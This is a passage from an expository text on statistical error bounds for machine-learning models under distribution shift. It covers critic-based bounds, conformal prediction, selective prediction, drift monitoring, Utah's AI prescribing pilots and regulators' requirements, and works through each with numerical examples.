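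A developer could also make an estimator more cautious by adding a constant. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this, choosing the constant on ten datasets and testing it on the eleventh. With a target coverage of 0.95, average thresholded confidence reached 0.944, with a mean absolute error of 0.150, the same as the logit bound's. Its coverage was within four cases out of 90 of the critic's. The two differed mainly in their failures, where the adjusted estimates were too low by 0.088 on average. With a target of 0.99, the estimator's mean error roughly doubled to 0.309, and its coverage only reached 0.978.

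### Better critics and tighter bounds

Training a critic is difficult where the domains overlap, because the critic has to agree with h on source images and disagree with it on very similar target images. Mishra and Liu argue that this conflict makes critics more pessimistic than necessary. They train a domain classifier and use it to give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs, so the critic disagrees with h mostly outside the overlap.

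This also requires assuming that, within the overlap, h contributes no more to the target error than to the source error. That assumption fails in the brightness example. All four levels occur in both domains, so the whole input space can count as overlap, and the target error of 0.4 would have to be at most the source error of 0.2. The target error is higher because the target has more scans of the kind that h gets wrong, even though the labelling rule is the same in both domains.

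For ordinary training with logits, Mishra and Liu's method made the bound a better prediction of accuracy, reducing the mean absolute error from 0.153 to 0.119, but a worse guarantee, as coverage fell from 0.989 to 0.934. They describe the coverage as reliable, and it is far above that of the estimators. But with δ at 0.01, a valid bound should fail in at most about 1% of cases, and this one failed in 6.6%. They suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

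Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a problem in the opposite direction. The usual training methods cannot directly maximise a count of disagreements, so they minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also maximises the discrepancy, given unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. Marchant and colleagues prove that Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate is inconsistent when there are more than two labels.

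The error occurs on inputs that are slightly more likely in the target than in the source. The critic should disagree with h on all of them, because each adds more to the target disagreement than to the source disagreement. With K labels, the old surrogate instead makes the critic agree with h when the density ratio w(x) is between 1 and 2 − 2/K. For ten labels, this covers inputs up to 1.8 times as likely in the target as in the source. The critic's discrepancy is then too small, which makes the bound too small. With two labels, the interval is empty, so this error does not occur.

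Their replacement loss penalises the critic by −ln(1 − p) on each target input, where p is the probability that the critic gives to h's label. The loss is consistent for any number of labels, but the proof allows every possible critic, and in that setting the bound approaches 1 for hospitals that are easy to tell apart. For the linear critics that developers use, the evidence is experimental. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For domain-adversarial networks, the number of false bounds fell from 13 to 6.

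A better search gives larger bounds, sometimes much larger. The table shows results for four shifts from a further experiment with ordinary training. Marchant and colleagues ran the experiment only once per shift and caution against relying on individual values.

| Shift | True error | Bound, old loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 to frosted images | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.567 |
| CIFAR100 to spattered images | 0.300 | 0.842 | 1.000 |
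| Product pictures to real photographs | 0.246 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| One set of ImageNet subgroups to another | 0.465 | 0.484 | 0.442 |

With the new loss, the bound was 1.000 for seven of the 17 shifts in this experiment, all with many labels. When there are many labels, a critic that can recognise target images and give them all the same label disagrees with h on nearly all of them. The earlier bounds may therefore have looked tight partly because the search did not reach the worst critic. The last row shows that even the new loss does not always find a damaging enough critic.

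Marchant and colleagues also altered some of the target images to widen the gap between the true error and the bound, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. The more images they altered, the further the bound fell below the true error. With half the images altered, the true error in the last row rose to 0.697, while the bound with the new loss was 0.470. The argument that nobody chose the target data to defeat the model does not apply to spam filters or fraud detectors, because spammers and fraudsters adapt their inputs to avoid detection.

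### Why small δ is the hard case

Rosenfeld and Garg plotted how often their bound failed for different values of δ. With ordinary training, the failure rate never exceeded δ. In Marchant and colleagues' replication, the failure rate exceeded δ for both losses when δ was small. The replication included domain-adversarial networks, which may explain part of the excess.

Small values of δ matter most, because a hospital has little use for a bound that may be false one time in five. Larger values can also conceal failures of a method's assumption. Suppose the critic is far too weak on 2% of shifts. At δ = 0.2, these failures would go unnoticed within the permitted 20%, but at δ = 0.001 the method would fail 20 times as often as it should. Lowering δ does little to prevent these failures. With 1,000 examples from each domain, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the sample term only from 0.107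 to 0.131, which is enough to cover rarer sampling errors but not a critic whose discrepancy is 0.2 too small.

### From many shifts to one

Coverage over benchmarks and the δ in the theorem measure different probabilities. The δ accounts only for the chance of an unlucky sample from one fixed pair of domains. If the assumption fails badly for that pair, nearly every large sample gives a false bound, so a hospital that collected its images again would probably get another false bound. Coverage is the share of tested shifts on which the bound holds. It applies to a new shift only if that shift comes from the same population as the tested ones, just as a hold-out bound applies only to patients from the population that supplied the held-out examples.

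Even then, few tests exist. With features, the bound held in all 90 ordinary cases. If these were independent draws from a population of shifts, the failure rate could still be as high as 3.3%, at 95% confidence. But the 90 cases come from about 30 target domains, each tested with three kinds of training. Counting only the 30 domains raises the limit to 9.5%. The domains come from 11 datasets, four of them built from ImageNet, and counting only the datasets raises the limit to 24%. Showing at the same confidence level that a method fails on fewer than 1% of shifts would take 299 independent shifts with no failures.

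It is also hard to say what population the benchmarks represent, because researchers chose the datasets for being available, labelled and interesting rather than sampling them at random from the shifts that occur in deployment. The datasets include frosted photographs, drawings of household objects and satellite images from later years, but only one medical task, detecting tumours in tissue slides.

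A meaningful population is easier to define for a single product. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) study models trained on data from several hospitals and then used at others. Since no absolute guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the populations relate, they propose a conditional goal. On a new domain, the learned model should do nearly as well as the worst of the models in the class that have low error on every observed domain. The logic resembles that of the critic, and this guarantee also becomes vacuous if the observed domains fail to rule out a bad model.

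Stronger guarantees are possible when the domains are drawn at random from a distribution over domains. Both the number of domains and the number of patients in each then matter. For a pneumonia classifier, a developer could draw hospitals at random from a list of likely customers, label images at each, and count how often the critic's bound holds. The result would apply to another hospital drawn from the same list. In practice, the hospitals that can supply labels tend to be large and well funded, while Dwork and colleagues are concerned with rural hospitals that can't supply them.

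## What a bound would have to cover once a model is deployed

Suppose a hospital has a bound of 0.05 on a pneumonia classifier's target error, at 95% confidence. Six premises connect that number to the conclusion that the classifier is safe to use there:

1. The target sample came from the patients on whom doctors will use the model.
2. Those patients, and the rule for labelling them, stay the same.
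3. The model stays the same.
4. The assumptions behind the bound are true.
5. The average error rate captures the harm that mistakes cause.
6. The bound is below the highest error rate that the hospital can tolerate.

The theorem behind the bound proves none of these, and each can fail while the theorem remains true.

### From the number to the decision

An error bound may cover a whole archive of X-rays, but doctors may use the model on only some of the patients it represents. If they use it only at night, and night images make up 20% of the archive, a bound of 0.05 for the whole archive allows an error of up to 0.25 at night. Using the model can also change which patients get X-rays. If automatic reading makes X-rays cheaper, doctors may order them for people who are less ill, and pneumonia then becomes rarer among the images.

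Any doubt about a bound's assumptions must be added to δ. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the covariate shift assumption fails can count on only 85% confidence in a 95% bound that relies on it. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises that figure to just under 90%, and no choice of δ can raise it above 90%.

An average error rate counts all mistakes equally, although missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm. A hospital that considers one miss as bad as 50 false alarms could instead bound the average harm, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 50. But the harm in a single case then ranges from 0 to 50, so with 10,000 labelled images the Hoeffding margin grows from 0.012 to 0.61 false alarms per patient. The hospital could also bound the share of pneumonia patients whom the model misses, but that requires labelled pneumonia cases. At a prevalence of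 1%, as in the Indiana data, finding each one means labelling about 100 images.

The tolerable error rate depends on what would happen without the model. In a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day, an error rate of 0.05 means ten wrong readings a day. That could be an improvement if the images would otherwise wait a week for a radiologist, but unacceptable if a radiologist already reads each one within the hour and makes fewer mistakes.

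### What labelled target cases buy

If the hospital has labelled cases from the domain of use, it can apply the hold-out bound to them without assuming anything about the shift. The calculation is simplest when the model makes no mistakes on n random cases. A model with a true error of p does this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the true error of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

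| Labelled cases | Limit with no mistakes | Limit with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1.6 in a million |

Most hospitals have the resources to show that a model's error is below 1%, but almost none can show that it is below one in a million. A model also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true error of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake.

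Target labels are valuable even when the model makes mistakes. If it misclassifies 15 of 300 labeled target images, the exact 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 0.076. For a model with a true error of 0.05, the bound from Rosenfeld and Garg's critic would typically be about 0.20.

The hospital could instead use its labels to improve the model. *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) studies this choice for linear models. If the shift can be arbitrary, a few target labels generally can't bring a learner close to the best possible target error, even with unlimited source data and unlabelled target data. If the shift affects only a few directions in the data, the number of labels needed grows with the number of those directions, not with the total number of features.

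Labels used for training can't be reused in a hold-out bound. Labels used only to choose between finished models can be, but the bound then requires more of them. Ha and Chen train several candidates from different starting points and pick the best on a small labelled set. If a hospital did this with five candidates and wanted to certify whichever made no mistakes, it would need 459 labelled cases instead of the 299 needed for a single model, because the five candidates have to share the allowed failure probability δ.

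### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah authorised a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months from the day the system becomes available to customers. It relaxes certain rules for Nolla Health and incorporates the company's safety protocol, but states that it is not an endorsement or approval of the technology.

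*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. If the physicians found no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The first stage also protects patients directly, since a physician can stop a bad prescription.

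Both limits treat the physician's judgement as the correct label. If reviewers notice only four in five mistakes, finding none in 500 patients limits the true error rate to 0.75% rather than 0.6%. Reviewers may miss more than one in five if they see the system's decision before forming their own.

The limits also assume that the reviewed patients are independent draws from the population that will later use the service. The order in which patients arrive might violate this assumption, although using the same system for every patient does not. The first 500 customers may be younger or healthier than later ones, or may have come through one advertising campaign. Patients can also resemble one another closely, as when siblings sign up together or one person returns several times. In an extreme case, the 500 patients might form 50 groups, with the system either right or wrong for everyone in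 a group. They would then provide only as much evidence as 50 independent patients, and the limit would be 5.8%.

Changing the model restarts the count of patients without a mistake, because the earlier results came from the old version. Suppose the company finds a mistake at patient 60, changes the system, and then has no mistakes up to patient 500. The 440 later patients give an upper limit of about 0.7% on the new version's error rate. The first 60 count only if the company can show that the change did not affect those decisions.

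Restarting the count after every mistake introduces another problem. Suppose a system has a true error of 1% and the company's fixes have no effect. The system will still eventually get 299 cases in a row right, after about 1,900 cases on average. The usual calculation would then put its error below 1% with 95% confidence, even though a system with a 1% error was certain to have such a run. To prevent this, the company has to divide δ among all the versions it might test.

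These numbers cannot rule out rare harms. A system that made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of making none in the first 500. The pilot limits such harm by allowing the system to choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which probably does more for safety than the number of patients reviewed.

An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% of prescriptions after that. If they find no mistakes in the first 250, the upper limit on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. Counting each class separately is sensible because a system could be reliable for one kind of drug and unreliable for another.

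Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. A system that disagreed with physicians on 1% of renewals would have about an 8% chance of showing no disagreements in 250 renewals. With two disagreements in 250, the upper limit on the disagreement rate would be 2.5%. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to officials with concerns about this pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

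### When a program can check the answers

Labels take much less work to obtain if a program can produce them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program, the verifier, can mark right or wrong. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026), Zhu, Alur and Kang computed error bounds for models trained this way.

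Their bound is a compression bound like the one for safety judges, but it has to deal with an extra source of chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The proof treats the random numbers as an extra input, drawn independently of the model, which makes each answer a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model. With k answers to each of n_S training problems and a model that takes L bits to describe, the true accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the measured accuracy minus

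(1 + 1/√k) · √( (L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n_S ).

Getting L small enough takes several steps:

1. Train a teacher model with ordinary LoRA.
2. Train a student with only 3,984 adjustable values to imitate the teacher's choice of words.
3. Round those values to five levels.

Describing each student took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, on top of a fixed base model with four billion parameters. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' performance. Training the same small set of values without a teacher lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

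The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy in all four domains (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries). It was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the bounds prove that the student learned something in training that carries over to new problems of the same kind. For database queries, one version of the bound guaranteed an accuracy of 0.56, compared with measured accuracies of 0.64 for the student and 0.04 for the base model. That guarantee still allows an error rate of up to 0.44, which few companies would accept for queries that nobody checks.

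If the verifier can mark fresh problems, a hold-out bound is simpler and tighter than the compression bound. With 4,096 fresh problems and δ = 0.05, its margin is 1.9 points, and it could certify the more accurate teacher. Unlike the compression bound, it would not require the base model to be independent of the training problems. That independence is as doubtful for public collections here as it was for the safety judges.

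Zhu and colleagues extend their result to new kinds of problems with what is in effect a hold-out bound. They sample problems from the new domain, have the verifier mark the answers, and subtract a margin from the measured accuracy. L drops out of the formula because the training did not use these problems. They tested each student in the three domains it had not trained on, and the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's accuracy in nine of the twelve student-domain pairs. Training on mathematics transferred best, and its guarantee for general-knowledge questions was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy.

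The paper describes all twelve bounds as non-vacuous. But for student models trained in other domains, the bounds guaranteed less than 13% accuracy on database queries, which is too low to be useful in practice. The paper also states that its bounds fail under domain shift unless labelled data from the new domain are available.

The verifiers in these experiments still need some labels. The mathematics verifier compares an answer with a stored reference answer, and the database verifier compares a query's result with that of a correct query. In a new domain, somebody has to supply those references, which are labels. A verifier solves the missing-label problem only if it can check an answer without a reference. A proof checker can do this, and so can software tests once someone has written them, although a program may pass its tests and still be wrong. Such a verifier can also run during use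 and reject each failed answer, so the average error rate matters less.

No such verifier exists for chest X-rays, because a program that could reliably tell from an image whether a patient has pneumonia would itself be the classifier the hospital wants. A later laboratory result or the course of the illness can settle the question, but only for some patients and only after the decision has been made.

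### Guarantees about sets of labels

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of labels for each input, and the set contains the correct label with a stated probability, such as 90%. It scores how badly each label fits an input, then uses labelled calibration examples to find the threshold that 90% of the correct labels' scores do not exceed. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below that threshold.

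The promise gives little information about how often single answers are wrong. A pneumonia classifier could meet it by returning both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" for every difficult image, which always includes the correct label but leaves the decision to the radiologist. Such sets can still be useful if most contain a single label, because the larger ones mark the cases that need attention.

The basic method requires calibration examples from the target domain. Under covariate shift, a developer can weight source examples by the density ratio instead. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, work out what happens when those weights are only estimates. If the method aims for a miss rate of α, then with high probability the true miss rate in the target domain is at most

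α + Δ_w · Δ_s + Δ_c + η.

Δ_w is the average error in the weights, E_S|w(x) − ŵ(x)|. Δ_s is half the largest difference in miss rates between kinds of input. Δ_c measures how much the labelling rule has changed between domains, and η is a sampling margin. For example, if α is 0.10, Δ_w is 0.4 and Δ_s is 0.2, the errors in the weights can raise the miss rate to 0.18, even with unlimited data and an unchanged labelling rule.

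The product is useful because wrong weights do no harm if the sets miss equally often for every kind of input. The developer can study Δ_s with the calibration data and compute η. But Lou and Luo state that nobody can determine Δ_w without the true density ratio, and that unlabelled target data give no information about Δ_c. So the formula is a valid upper bound, but a hospital cannot fully calculate it.

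Several methods were also compared by how often their true miss rate exceeded a target of 10%. For a method with a 95% guarantee, this should happen in at most 5% of trials.

| Test | Methods that ignore the shift | Weighted, guarantee on average only | Lou and Luo's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 85% to 92% | 43% | 5.0% |
| Wealth estimates from satellite images | 26% to 29% | 19% | 1.6% |
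| Photographs of clothing | 100% | 45% | 6.5% |

The weighted method guarantees only that the miss rate averages 10% over many calibration samples, so the middle column does not show a fault in the method. A hospital has a single calibration sample, which could easily be among the unlucky 43%. The satellite result, the only one with a naturally occurring shift, covers just the trials that passed a check for overlap.

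On the clothing images, the failure rate of Lou and Luo's method rose from 6.5% to 28.0% when the domain classifier received less information about each image. The estimated weights became too even. The effective sample size stayed at about 80% of the actual sample size, so no check for poor overlap detected a problem. The same happened on Enabe and Provasi's tabular data.

As with the critic's bound, a wide sampling margin can hide a method's failure until more data narrow the margin. In another artificial test, a method that ignored the shift exceeded its target in only 5.7% of trials with ten calibration examples, but in every trial with 250. With ten examples, Lou and Luo's method returned no threshold in 93% of trials, which is better when there is so little evidence.

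A developer could also calibrate on unlabelled target inputs, treating the model's own predictions as the labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proves a lower limit on this method's coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the correct label. The limit is the coverage the developer aims for, minus the model's source loss, minus the product of how quickly the model's scores can change and how far the inputs in each class have moved. If the aim is 80%, the loss is 0.05 and the product is 0.30, the guaranteed coverage is 45%. The proof assumes that each label is as common in the target domain as in the source. It also takes the size of the movement as known in advance, because measuring it within each class would require target labels.

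The experiments aimed for 80% coverage on images with altered appearance and added noise. The table shows the strongest distortion for each dataset, with the average number of labels per prediction set in brackets. The tuned method replaces the model's least certain predictions with random labels, which makes the prediction sets larger.

| Images | Calibrated on source labels | Calibrated on own predictions | Tuned method | Calibrated on target labels |
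|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10 classes) | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR10 (10 classes) | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 56% (5.0) | 26% (0.8) | 86% (24.6) | 80% (17.1) |

The tuned method came close to the coverage goal on CIFAR10, fell well short on digits, and produced unnecessarily large sets on CIFAR100. A developer without target labels couldn't tell which of these had happened. Even with target labels, the developer could restore coverage on the ten-class datasets only by using prediction sets that contained about half the classes, because the model had lost most of its ability to tell them apart.

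### Guarantees for a model that can decline to answer

A selective predictor answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes other cases to a person. The developer needs to certify its precision, the share of answered cases it gets right. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a developer with limited labels can obtain such a certificate.

Suppose a developer wants to certify, at 95% confidence, that a model's precision is at least 90%. If the true precision is 95%, the developer needs 179 labelled cases among those the model would answer to have an 80% chance of succeeding. Certifying 50 groups of patients at once takes 450 such cases per group. If the true precision is 91%, the number rises to 13,407 per group. The number of cases needed depends much less on the number of groups than on the gap between the true and required precision.

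Priye and colleagues measured how many cases four models could answer with a certificate. The last column counts only the groups, such as types of skin lesion, that have their own certificate.

| Task | Accuracy on all cases | Answered at 80% precision | Answered at 90% precision | At 90%, separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's tool calls | 0.83 | 79% | 17% | 9% |
| Comment moderation | 0.89 | 100% | 97% | 85% |
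| Skin lesions | 0.86 | 100% | 52% | 46% |
| Recommendations | 0.76 | 65% | 32% | 4% |

For skin lesions, a certified precision of 90% means sending about half the patients to a doctor. That may still be worthwhile, since the model would handle the other half. But the result depends on how well the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes, and no doctor would review a wrong answer given with high confidence.

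These certificates hold only for the distribution that the labeled data came from. Priye and colleagues tested this with a model that sorts users' requests by intent. When the share of requests outside the model's categories rose to 30%, precision fell to 0.753, below the required 0.90. Reweighting with the exact label frequencies raised precision to 0.935, but the model then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights it answered 68.7%, but precision was 0.867, still below the requirement.

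A changed labelling rule did more damage. The simulation left the inputs unchanged and turned some of the model's confident correct answers into mistakes, so density ratios cannot help. When the change affected 5% of these answers, new labels restored a precision of 0.913, but the model could answer only about half the requests. At 10%, no run produced a certificate.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

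Checking a sample of cases during use can miss a change in the domain. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic. When the labelling rule changed by 2.5%, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Monitoring is slow to detect a rise in error. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 540 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If people label one case in 20, the model will have handled about 10,800 cases by then and made about 270 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate. Labelling a larger share shortens the delay but costs more, and repeated testing requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. With a 10% sample, like the one in the Doctronic pilot, about nine mistakes go unreviewed for each one that a physician sees.

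Monitoring the inputs alone is cheaper and can catch a new scanner quickly, but it can't detect a changed labelling rule.

A developer might instead try to allow for future changes in advance. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers a world that switches between a calm state and a crisis. Let π be the share of crisis cases in the training data and q their share in the future, and let R₀ and R₁ be the model's errors in the calm state and in a crisis. The future error then exceeds the error on the training mixture by exactly

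(q − π) · (R₁ − R₀).

Suppose a pneumonia model has an error rate of 0.04 in ordinary months and 0.20 during an epidemic. If 5% of the training data came from epidemics and 30% of next winter's patients will, its overall error rate will rise by 0.25 × 0.16, or 0.04. The hospital cannot determine the 30% figure from its current images.

If the training data contain no crisis, more data from calm periods don't help. Poudel proves that there are pairs of worlds with identical calm periods but different crises in which every learner must have extra error in at least one of the two worlds. This extra error is at least the probability of a crisis times half the HΔH-divergence between the calm state and the crisis. The argument is similar to the one about two worlds with reversed target labels, except that here the missing labels are in the future.

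Poudel also states that every certificate valid for all possible futures must include a penalty for the unknown mixture, proportional to the divergence between the states. This claim is too strong if the developer has enough labelled examples of both states to bound R₀ and R₁ separately, because the larger of the two bounds covers every future mixture. If the model does equally well in both states, using the larger bound adds almost nothing, however large the divergence is. For the pneumonia model, the limit would be slightly above 0.20 and would cover any epidemic of the kind already seen, but not a new kind.

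Stock-market data show how hard it is to forecast the mixture. Poudel used 25 years of prices to train models to predict whether ten share indices would rise or fall the next day. A classifier could easily tell calm periods from crises. When the penalty used the share of crisis days that occurred later, its rank correlation with the change in error was 0.729. When it used only information from the training period, the correlation was 0.084, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The higher correlation is partly automatic, because the calculated change in error also includes the later share of crisis days. The lower correlation is the relevant one for someone deciding in advance, and it doesn't support using the penalty as a forecast.

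### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning lists quantifiable generalisation bounds among its objectives for developers. A 2020 report by the agency and the company Daedalean discussed how learning theory could supply them. In the concept paper, the agency also asks developers to define the operating conditions they designed the model for and to monitor whether inputs stay within them. These requirements address what a bound assumes about the sampled domain and its stability.

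The usual safety target for a catastrophic failure on a large passenger aircraft is about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. A 1% limit on a network's error can help meet this target only if other parts of the aircraft catch almost all of the network's mistakes and don't fail in the same situations as the network.

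Medical regulators put more weight on testing and follow-up. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for test data independent of the training data, patients who represent the intended population, tests under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after deployment. A manufacturer can meet them with a hold-out test on suitable patients, without a bound that corrects for domain shift.

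Under guidance that the American regulator finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan of future changes to a model, including the tests that each new version must pass. Even with such a plan, the evidence for one version does not carry over to the next. If a manufacturer tries ten versions on the same test set and releases one that makes no mistakes, it needs 528 cases to limit the error to 1% with 95% confidence, compared with 299 for a single version. It must also choose all ten versions without looking at the results on those cases.
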